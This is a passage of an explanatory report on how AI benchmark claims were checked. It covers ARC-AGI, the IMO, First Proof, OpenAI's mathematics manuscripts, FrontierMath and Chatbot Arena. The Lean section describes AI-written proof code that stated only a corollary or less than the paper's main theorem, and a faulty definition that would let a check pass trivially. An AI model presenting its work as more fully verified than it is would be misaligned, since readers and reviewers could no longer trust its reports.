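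The number of tokens was the same throughout, and none of these figures is what OpenAI spent. The choice of price still mattered because ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit. The 75.7 per cent run qualified for first place at the original price and qualifies at the current one. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost about $20,000, exceeding the limit. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

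### What OpenAI decided and what it kept to itself

ARC Prize wrote the tasks, held the answers and published the scores, but it chose the two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction". OpenAI could therefore have picked settings that favored o3. The harm was limited because ARC Prize published both results and the number of samples used for each.

OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked. Chollet, who wrote the report, could only speculate that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising. Without a description, outsiders could not reproduce the result or work out how the system had chosen its answers from 1,024 attempts. CASP faced the same problem with AlphaFold 2 in 2020, but in both cases the scores remain valid without the explanation.

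The training data caused more argument. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on some of ARC's public tasks, but gave no further details. ARC Prize's two accounts differ on how much. The December report says 75 per cent of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published four months later, says "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that means all 800 public tasks, OpenAI trained o3 on 600 of them, including at least 200 from the public evaluation set. The public scores of 82.8 and 91.5 per cent would then partly reflect tasks that o3 had trained on. The December report's wording is more specific and seems more likely to be right. The semi-private scores are unaffected either way, because those tasks were not public.

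Critics objected that o3 had practised for a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. They argued that after 300 puzzles in the same format, the next hundred are less unfamiliar, and that people can solve them without practice. The reply is that the training set is meant for training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers intended those tasks to expose test-takers to all the "Core Knowledge" that the puzzles require, which is the kind of knowledge young children have, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted.

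The reply shows that OpenAI broke no rule, but not how much of the 75.7 per cent came from practising on the 300 examples. ARC Prize acknowledged in December that it had not tested a version of o3 without that practice. A system that has learned a format from 300 examples may also be less adaptable than one that needs none, even if both score the same.

Chollet still called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Greenblatt's 43 per cent shows that extra computing power could help an older model more than the 5 per cent baseline suggests, though it was far below o3's score. Chollet also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He pointed out that even in the larger run o3 had failed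 about 9 per cent of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. He expected it to score under 30 per cent on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would score over 95 per cent without training.

### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize renamed the December system "o3-preview" and published scores for the new one six days after the release:

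| Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | – |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |

In the medium run, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60 per cent.

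At the high reasoning setting, o3 returned only 37 answers, of which 82 per cent were right. ARC Prize kept this score off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first, so the 37 were not a fair sample. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30 per cent.

OpenAI had changed several things at once. It said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, that customers could not use as much computing as o3-preview had, and that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products. The released model could also process images, whereas o3-preview had worked only with text. The drop from 75.7 to 53 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much the ARC training had helped.

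In December, OpenAI did have a system that could solve the reported share of puzzles, which it had almost certainly never seen. But customers who bought access to o3 in April because of the December score got a different, weaker system. They could not have learned this from ARC Prize's first report, because testing an unreleased model doesn't show what the company will eventually sell. They could learn it from the retest, which came soon enough to be useful.

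By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per task. The released o3 had scored 2.9 per cent at a slightly higher cost per task.

### Writing the rules down

In November 2025 ARC Prize announced a programme called ARC Prize Verified, partly because companies were publishing ARC scores from tests they had run themselves, using tasks and prompts they had chosen. Only scores from ARC Prize's hidden tasks now count as verified. Its written testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which would have ruled out o3's 87.5 per cent run. ARC Prize tests models with software that anyone can inspect, often at several reasoning levels, and promises to explain any level it leaves out. Companies and other sponsors cannot delay a result.

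Three academics review the policy but do not check individual results: Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Todd Gureckis of New York University and Vishal Misra of Columbia. Mitchell had described ARC as a promising benchmark in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). ARC Prize bases each score on a single run instead of an average, and on a test of about 100 tasks the margin of error is several points.

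Companies must agree to retain none of the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize admits that some may leak anyway, so it checks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Models should normally do better on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, so if the gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But a shrinking gap is weak evidence of a leak, because the gap also shrinks as a model nears a perfect score and there is less room for a difference. For o3-preview, it fell from 7 points to 4 just because OpenAI allowed more samples.

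The promise to keep no data can also affect the score. In February 2026, Johan Land's system, which used OpenAI's models, topped the verified ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 72.9 per cent. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that it scored 76.1 per cent in his own test on the public tasks. He thinks the difference came partly from unfamiliar tasks and partly from an unstable connection to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's no-retention mode also switched off the model's ability to call outside tools, so ARC Prize tested a slightly different system. A gap of three points is small for a self-reported score, and Land published both numbers.

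The Kaggle contest avoids the problem because no company's server receives the tasks. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private set (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), compared with a winning score of 24 per cent the year before. Four teams passed the 85 per cent mark that ARC Prize had set for its main prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

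Contestants could not tune their programs to the private tasks by submitting repeatedly. Under the 2025 rules in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, they saw their semi-private scores after each attempt, but ARC Prize calculated the private scores only after the contest closed. The entries are also open source, so other people can run them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which runs a publicly available language model on four graphics chips and has several agents write and test programs for each puzzle. It scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for o3 in 2024, although it concerns programs built for the contest.

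### One model, two verified scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and how to win by trial and error. People have solved all the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best model at launch scored 0.51 per cent on the semi-private games, and by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent.

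OpenAI thought the test was unfair to its model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. With OpenAI's harness, which kept that reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol's score roughly tripled.

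ARC Prize responded by testing OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets every model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's memory features. These runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, both above the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's policy.

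OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher score, 99.9 per cent, and said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The score was genuine and came from hidden games. But many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. That is still an enormous improvement, so Constantin's headline goes too far. Sol only tripled its score with a similar harness in OpenAI's July test, so Astra itself must account for much of the 99.9 per cent.

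Which number matters depends on the question. A customer who will use OpenAI's memory features anyway should care about the higher one, and somebody comparing models from different companies should start with the standard harness. Faisal reports these scores from December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
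| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The largest gap between a self-reported score and a verified one came in July 2026, when the best verified score was still 7.8 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 99 per cent for a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them as it plays. They measured this on the public games, which any developer can study. Also, if the first model scored below 80 on a game, a stronger model played it again and Schema kept the better result.

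Zeng and colleagues disclosed all of this, including that ARC Prize had not verified the score. Astra's results two months later made it more plausible that a better harness could add dozens of points, but they cannot show how Schema would do on games its developers had never seen.

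## How were AI results in mathematics judged, with and without official graders?

A computer can mark some mathematics questions as easily as it marks ARC puzzles. Every answer in the AIME, an American school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, and FrontierMath, a private collection of much harder questions, also asks for answers that a program can check. For a proof in ordinary language, an expert has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points out of 42 for proofs that their systems had written for the same new problems. Official graders had marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while three people engaged by OpenAI had marked OpenAI's.

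The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

### Seven points a problem

Markers called coordinators give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for that problem. A complete proof earns 7, one with a small gap might earn 6, and a useful first step might earn 1 or 2. In the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), one member of the UK team scored 7, 3, 1, 7, 7 and 1. The five points of partial credit for unfinished proofs raised the total from 21 to 26, enough for silver instead of bronze.

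The medal boundaries depend on how well the students do, so they can change from year to year. A gold medal took 35 points in 2025 but only 29 in 2026.

Markers are most likely to disagree about flawed proofs. Almost any marker would give 7 to a complete, correct proof, but two careful markers could reasonably differ over whether to deduct one point or three for a missing step.

### The same score from different graders

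Google DeepMind used an advanced version of its Gemini model in Deep Think mode, and OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. Both systems got full marks on problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Only 6 of the 630 students got full marks on problem 6, and only 55 others got partial marks.

| Job | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problems | The IMO | The IMO |
| Running the system | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
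| Marking the proofs | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists, whom OpenAI engaged |
| Publishing the proofs | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the coordinators graded Gemini by the same criteria as the students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison reproduces OpenAI's statement that the three medallists marked each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores. OpenAI did not say how it had chosen or paid them.

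Official marking therefore meant that Google DeepMind did not pick its assessors and was held to the same standard as everyone else. This mattered more than usual in 2025 because, as Scientific American reported, the minimum score for a gold medal was 35. If a stricter marker had taken one point off any of OpenAI's five proofs, its total would have been 34, a silver score.

Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again, which made up for much of the weakness in OpenAI's arrangement. No one seems to have found a serious error. OpenAI's proofs were in a slightly strange format, but readers could follow the argument without trusting the company or its graders.

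Nobody could tell from the published proofs how the systems had produced them, and the IMO did not check. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing a company had used and whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Google DeepMind also said in its announcement that the review did not cover its system or process. Both companies said their models had kept to the students' time limits and had no internet access. The lack of internet access was important because solutions to IMO problems usually appear on public forums soon after each exam.

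An outside observer could also have counted the attempts. If a system has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a company that submits only the successful proof will get full marks. There is no evidence that either company had people choose among finished attempts in this way, though Gemini explored several solutions in parallel before answering. Terence Tao, a mathematician and IMO gold medallist, pointed out at the time that what AI can do depends on how people test it.

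The systems' preparation differed too. Google DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and some general tips on IMO problems, while OpenAI said its model was not built for the contest. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, later said a Deep Think system without this help could get the same score. The coordinators marked only the official submission, so their marking does not confirm his claim, though it may well be true.

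### The quarrel over timing and "gold"

OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, right after the closing ceremony and before the party, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July.

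Willison quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that his company had respected the IMO board's request to let independent experts verify the results and let the students receive their acclaim first. Google DeepMind published on the Monday because the IMO had given it permission by then. Willison also quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody had asked for a later date.

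These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI was not part of the official scheme and may never have received the longer request. Brown said the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, an option Brown said the IMO never offered it. The dispute was about courtesy to the students and does not affect either score.

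The argument about the word "gold" was more relevant to the evidence. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs under the IMO's official guidelines, so outsiders could not verify its claim to a gold medal (Jackson, 2025, *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*). OpenAI had made the slightly more modest claim of "gold medal-level performance", its graders were unanimous, and its proofs were public. Luong was right that only the official scheme could settle a score exactly on the boundary. But a score of 34 would have been almost as impressive, so his objection casts little doubt on what OpenAI's model could do.

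Google DeepMind had also picked its own graders in 2024, when it announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points, one short of gold. The graders were Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. Unlike OpenAI's graders in 2025, they were named in the announcement, so their reputations were at stake. They also had less to judge, because AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and a computer could check the steps.

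The 2024 score involved larger departures from contest conditions. Google DeepMind disclosed that experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand and that the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

### Public models and the 2026 contest

The public could not use either of the systems that scored 35. MathArena, an ETH Zurich project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models. It recruited its own judges, who marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them. The best performer, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31.5 per cent of the points, or about 13 out of 42. A student needed 19 for a bronze medal.

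MathArena's test was retrospective, but it began soon after the exams, and contamination is unlikely to be a concern given the low scores. Its result does not contradict Google DeepMind's, because Deep Think was a different system with more thinking time. As with the two versions of o3, customers could learn little from the announced score about the product they could use that week.

A year later the contest was no longer hard enough to separate the best systems. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored 100 per cent on the July 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

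The choice of grader matters less to a gold-medal claim when the score is 42 points than when it is 35. The gold boundary was 29, so a stricter grader would have had to take off 14 points, the value of two problems, to bring either model down to silver. The choice matters more to a claim of a perfect score, because losing one point would disprove it.

Even a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is weak evidence of research ability. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at university with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Olympiad problems also have solutions that a student can find in a few hours, while a research problem may take years and may have no solution of the expected kind.

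### Encrypted answers

In February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, a test built from their own research. Daniel Spielman, one of the group, told Scientific American that people at AI companies write almost all the papers about using language models in mathematics, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". The group posted ten questions to which its members had found but not yet published answers. Most were lemmas, small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result.

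The answers, each about five pages or less, had never appeared online. The organisers uploaded them in encrypted form so that participants could not read them, and gave participants a week before releasing the key on 13 February. Anyone who saved the encrypted file could then check that the organisers had not replaced an answer.

First Proof hid its answers as well as CASP did, but its first round had few other controls. Anyone could enter with any system, participants ran their own tests, and the organisers did not formally mark the results. Nature noted that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the AIs.

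OpenAI published its attempts at midnight Pacific time, just as the answers became readable, so it had no time to copy them. It first said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* gives the number with a high chance of being correct as "at least five". According to Scientific American, experts also found problems in other credible-looking proofs almost as soon as they could compare them with the answers. Most of the submissions looked convincing but turned out to be nonsense.

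Google and OpenAI between them at least partly solved eight of the ten problems, while the public managed three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists several possible reasons for the gap: better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Google's team said that its method involved "absolutely no human intervention", but nobody outside Google observed the process.

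### The second round

The organisers fixed most of these problems in their next test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They again collected ten unpublished results, with proofs of up to eight pages. This time they ran every system themselves on rented computers, with no human input after the start and a 24-hour limit. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, from academic teams, that call publicly available models.

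About 30 experts met at Harvard to mark the proofs. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each proof to two or three referees. Referees sorted the proofs into four grades, much as a journal would:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
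| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but repairing it would take significant effort |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade, meaning one of the top two. For two others, the best proof needed major revisions, and no system made real progress on the remaining problem, which was in geometry. Seven is the combined total for four systems, so individual systems may have solved fewer. The test was also harder than a random sample of unpublished lemmas would have been, because the organisers tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes before choosing them, and those models solved none of the final ten.

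The referees noticed faults that a single score would not have shown. The systems often wrote out the routine steps in detail but gave too little detail on the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result they needed. Several solutions to problem 2 copied phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees.

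The test was open only to public systems, so it could not confirm what Google and OpenAI had achieved in February with private ones. It did show that AI systems could prove some new research results without help under conditions an outsider controlled. No company's announcement that year had established as much about what AI could do unaided.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company had not yet released the papers. It had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They created an independent group, AGMAI, instead, according to the group's own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI's nine unpaid members include Gowers, who had marked the 2024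 Olympiad proofs, and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers.

The group published its advice eight days later, after collecting more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. AGMAI would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

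On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

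OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One contained an argument invalidated by a sign error, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had also repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but four days was too short for people to read most of the papers carefully.

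Errors can spread when new papers depend on one another. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page argument uses two other new results from the same release, so verifying it means checking those too.

### What a computer check settles

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. To check a proof, Lean breaks it into very small steps and tests whether each one follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A sign error in a necessary step would make the check fail, however plausible the surrounding text was.

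A person still has to read the statement that the code proves. For example, Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and in Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

The first line introduces an even whole number *n* greater than 2. The second line states that *n* is the sum of two primes, *p* and *q*. If the code included its own faulty definition of "prime" that counted every odd number, the theorem would be trivial, because any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1), and both of those are odd. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would not show whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

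Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written code. As of 12 November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release. Lean had also had a bug in the part that checks proofs, which justifies some caution but not dismissing the method.

The more common problem was that the code covered less than the paper, though OpenAI had never said that it covered everything. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's count of 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

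Sometimes the statement is easy to check. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A specialist can confirm the theorem by reading those nine lines and letting the computer check the proof.

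The proof's validity does not depend on who ran the model or how anyone found the proof. It would be just as valid if OpenAI had made a million attempts or if its staff had supplied the main idea. Checking a proof therefore requires no blinding.

### What it leaves open

A claim about the model's ability also depends on its failures. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems give a rate of 9.3 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 234 problems, or roughly 6 per cent of the 4,000. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent.

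These figures need not conflict, since the same model could solve 45 per cent of one list and 6 per cent of another. But a reader who knows only the successes cannot work out either rate. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, theHigherGeometer passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a 2 per cent success rate. The ten theorems would be equally true if OpenAI had tried only 12 problems, but the model would look far more reliable.

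OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the total in October, as AGMAI had asked. But the total still comes from the company, which chose the problems and ran every attempt. A list of 4,000 problems could include many that specialists had neglected or only a few, and adding or removing easy ones would change the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

The claim that the model worked alone also rests on OpenAI's word. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and a prompt can contain a useful idea. OpenAI also acknowledged that the result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure.

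First Proof's second round had an outside observer and a list of ten problems fixed before the systems started. OpenAI released hundreds of results without either safeguard. It could have added both by depositing an encrypted list of its 4,000 problems with AGMAI before the first attempt and letting an outsider watch a random sample of the runs.

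## Can an outside test mislead when the tester depends on the company?

Outside testers need money to write and run their tests, and they need access to unreleased systems. The company that built the system often supplies both. The tester may still do honest work, but readers can easily overestimate how independent a score is. Some readers made this mistake in December 2024 with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and others in April 2025 with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

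### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and sometimes several days. The contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks.

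On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. The previous best was 2 per cent, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had run the test itself. The same day, Epoch published a new version of its paper thanking OpenAI for support that nobody had mentioned publicly before.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this funding. Its author thought most people, including most contributors, had expected Epoch to keep the answers private and to be the only one running the test. Within days, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

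Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It also had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it had requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch.

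Outsiders had written the questions for the December test, but OpenAI had most of the answers, ran the model and announced the result, so the score was neither blind nor independent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, confirmed in January that Epoch had not yet verified the 25 per cent. He personally believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

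Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a comment on the LessWrong post. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work", he wrote. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying, but Epoch said in its official statement that the contract would have let it tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract only stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors about the funding without naming the company, but not systematically.

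Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters replied that OpenAI could still tune its models by running them on the problems repeatedly, which NBS had barred speech researchers from doing in 1987. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the promise he described covered only training.

### Why 25 per cent became 10

Epoch published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. It was about 10 per cent. The two tests differed in several ways:

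| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | Unreleased version of o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |

The released o3 was a different model from the December version, and it also scored lower on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had probably used more computing for the December figure. Gülen (2025) reports that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

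Epoch's own settings may have lowered o3's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly reaching it. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software than Epoch did.

The change of problems cannot account for the whole drop. If o3 solved a quarter of the 180 problems in December, it solved 45. Even if the later set of 290 included all 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5 per cent. The rest of the drop must have come from the model, the computing or the software, and outsiders cannot separate their effects because OpenAI never released the December version.

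OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10 per cent, so OpenAI had not hidden how much the settings mattered. But its marketing used the 25.2 per cent figure, and a reader who saw only that number would have expected too much from the version of o3 that went on sale.

OpenAI's access to the answers can't explain the drop either. It still had most of the answers in April, and seeing them could only have helped o3. It is harder to tell whether that access had inflated the December score. The best evidence comes from a later model's results on Tier 4, a group of especially hard problems that Epoch added in 2025. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch holds back the other 20. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. It solved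 25 per cent of the hidden problems and 11 per cent of the others, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Eight problems are too few to prove much, and they are weak evidence about o3.

### FrontierMath in 2026

The benchmark also had a problem unrelated to OpenAI's funding. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer, so both of o3's scores were less precise than they looked.

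Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems, but this access has not kept OpenAI in first place. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, compared with about 75 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

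Epoch has changed how it sets up new tests. In January 2025 it promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. In July 2026 it launched a collection of unsolved problems that it developed independently and owns outright. Anybody can buy access to the programs that check solutions, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The programs don't supply solutions, so buying access is much less of an advantage than having an answer key. A buyer could still make thousands of attempts in private and announce only the success.

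In September, Epoch AI added FrontierMath Erdős, a test of 68 problems that were still open in August (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Systems must prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget, which limits how much computing a company can use to get a good score.

### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie. The operators, who called themselves LMArena in 2025 and now use the name Arena, turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is:

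```
1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))
```

Ignoring ties, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of its votes, and one 11 points ahead should win just under 52 per cent.

A developer can learn what kind of response voters like and tune a model to produce it, even though the developer can't prepare for each question because visitors keep inventing new ones.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, gave a leaderboard rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version second. The downloadable model was different, and testers soon complained that it did not perform as well.

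LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the questions and responses. The experimental version's responses were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later. The ratings were close together, so the 30-place gap makes the difference look larger than it was, but Meta had still advertised the standard version with the experimental version's score.

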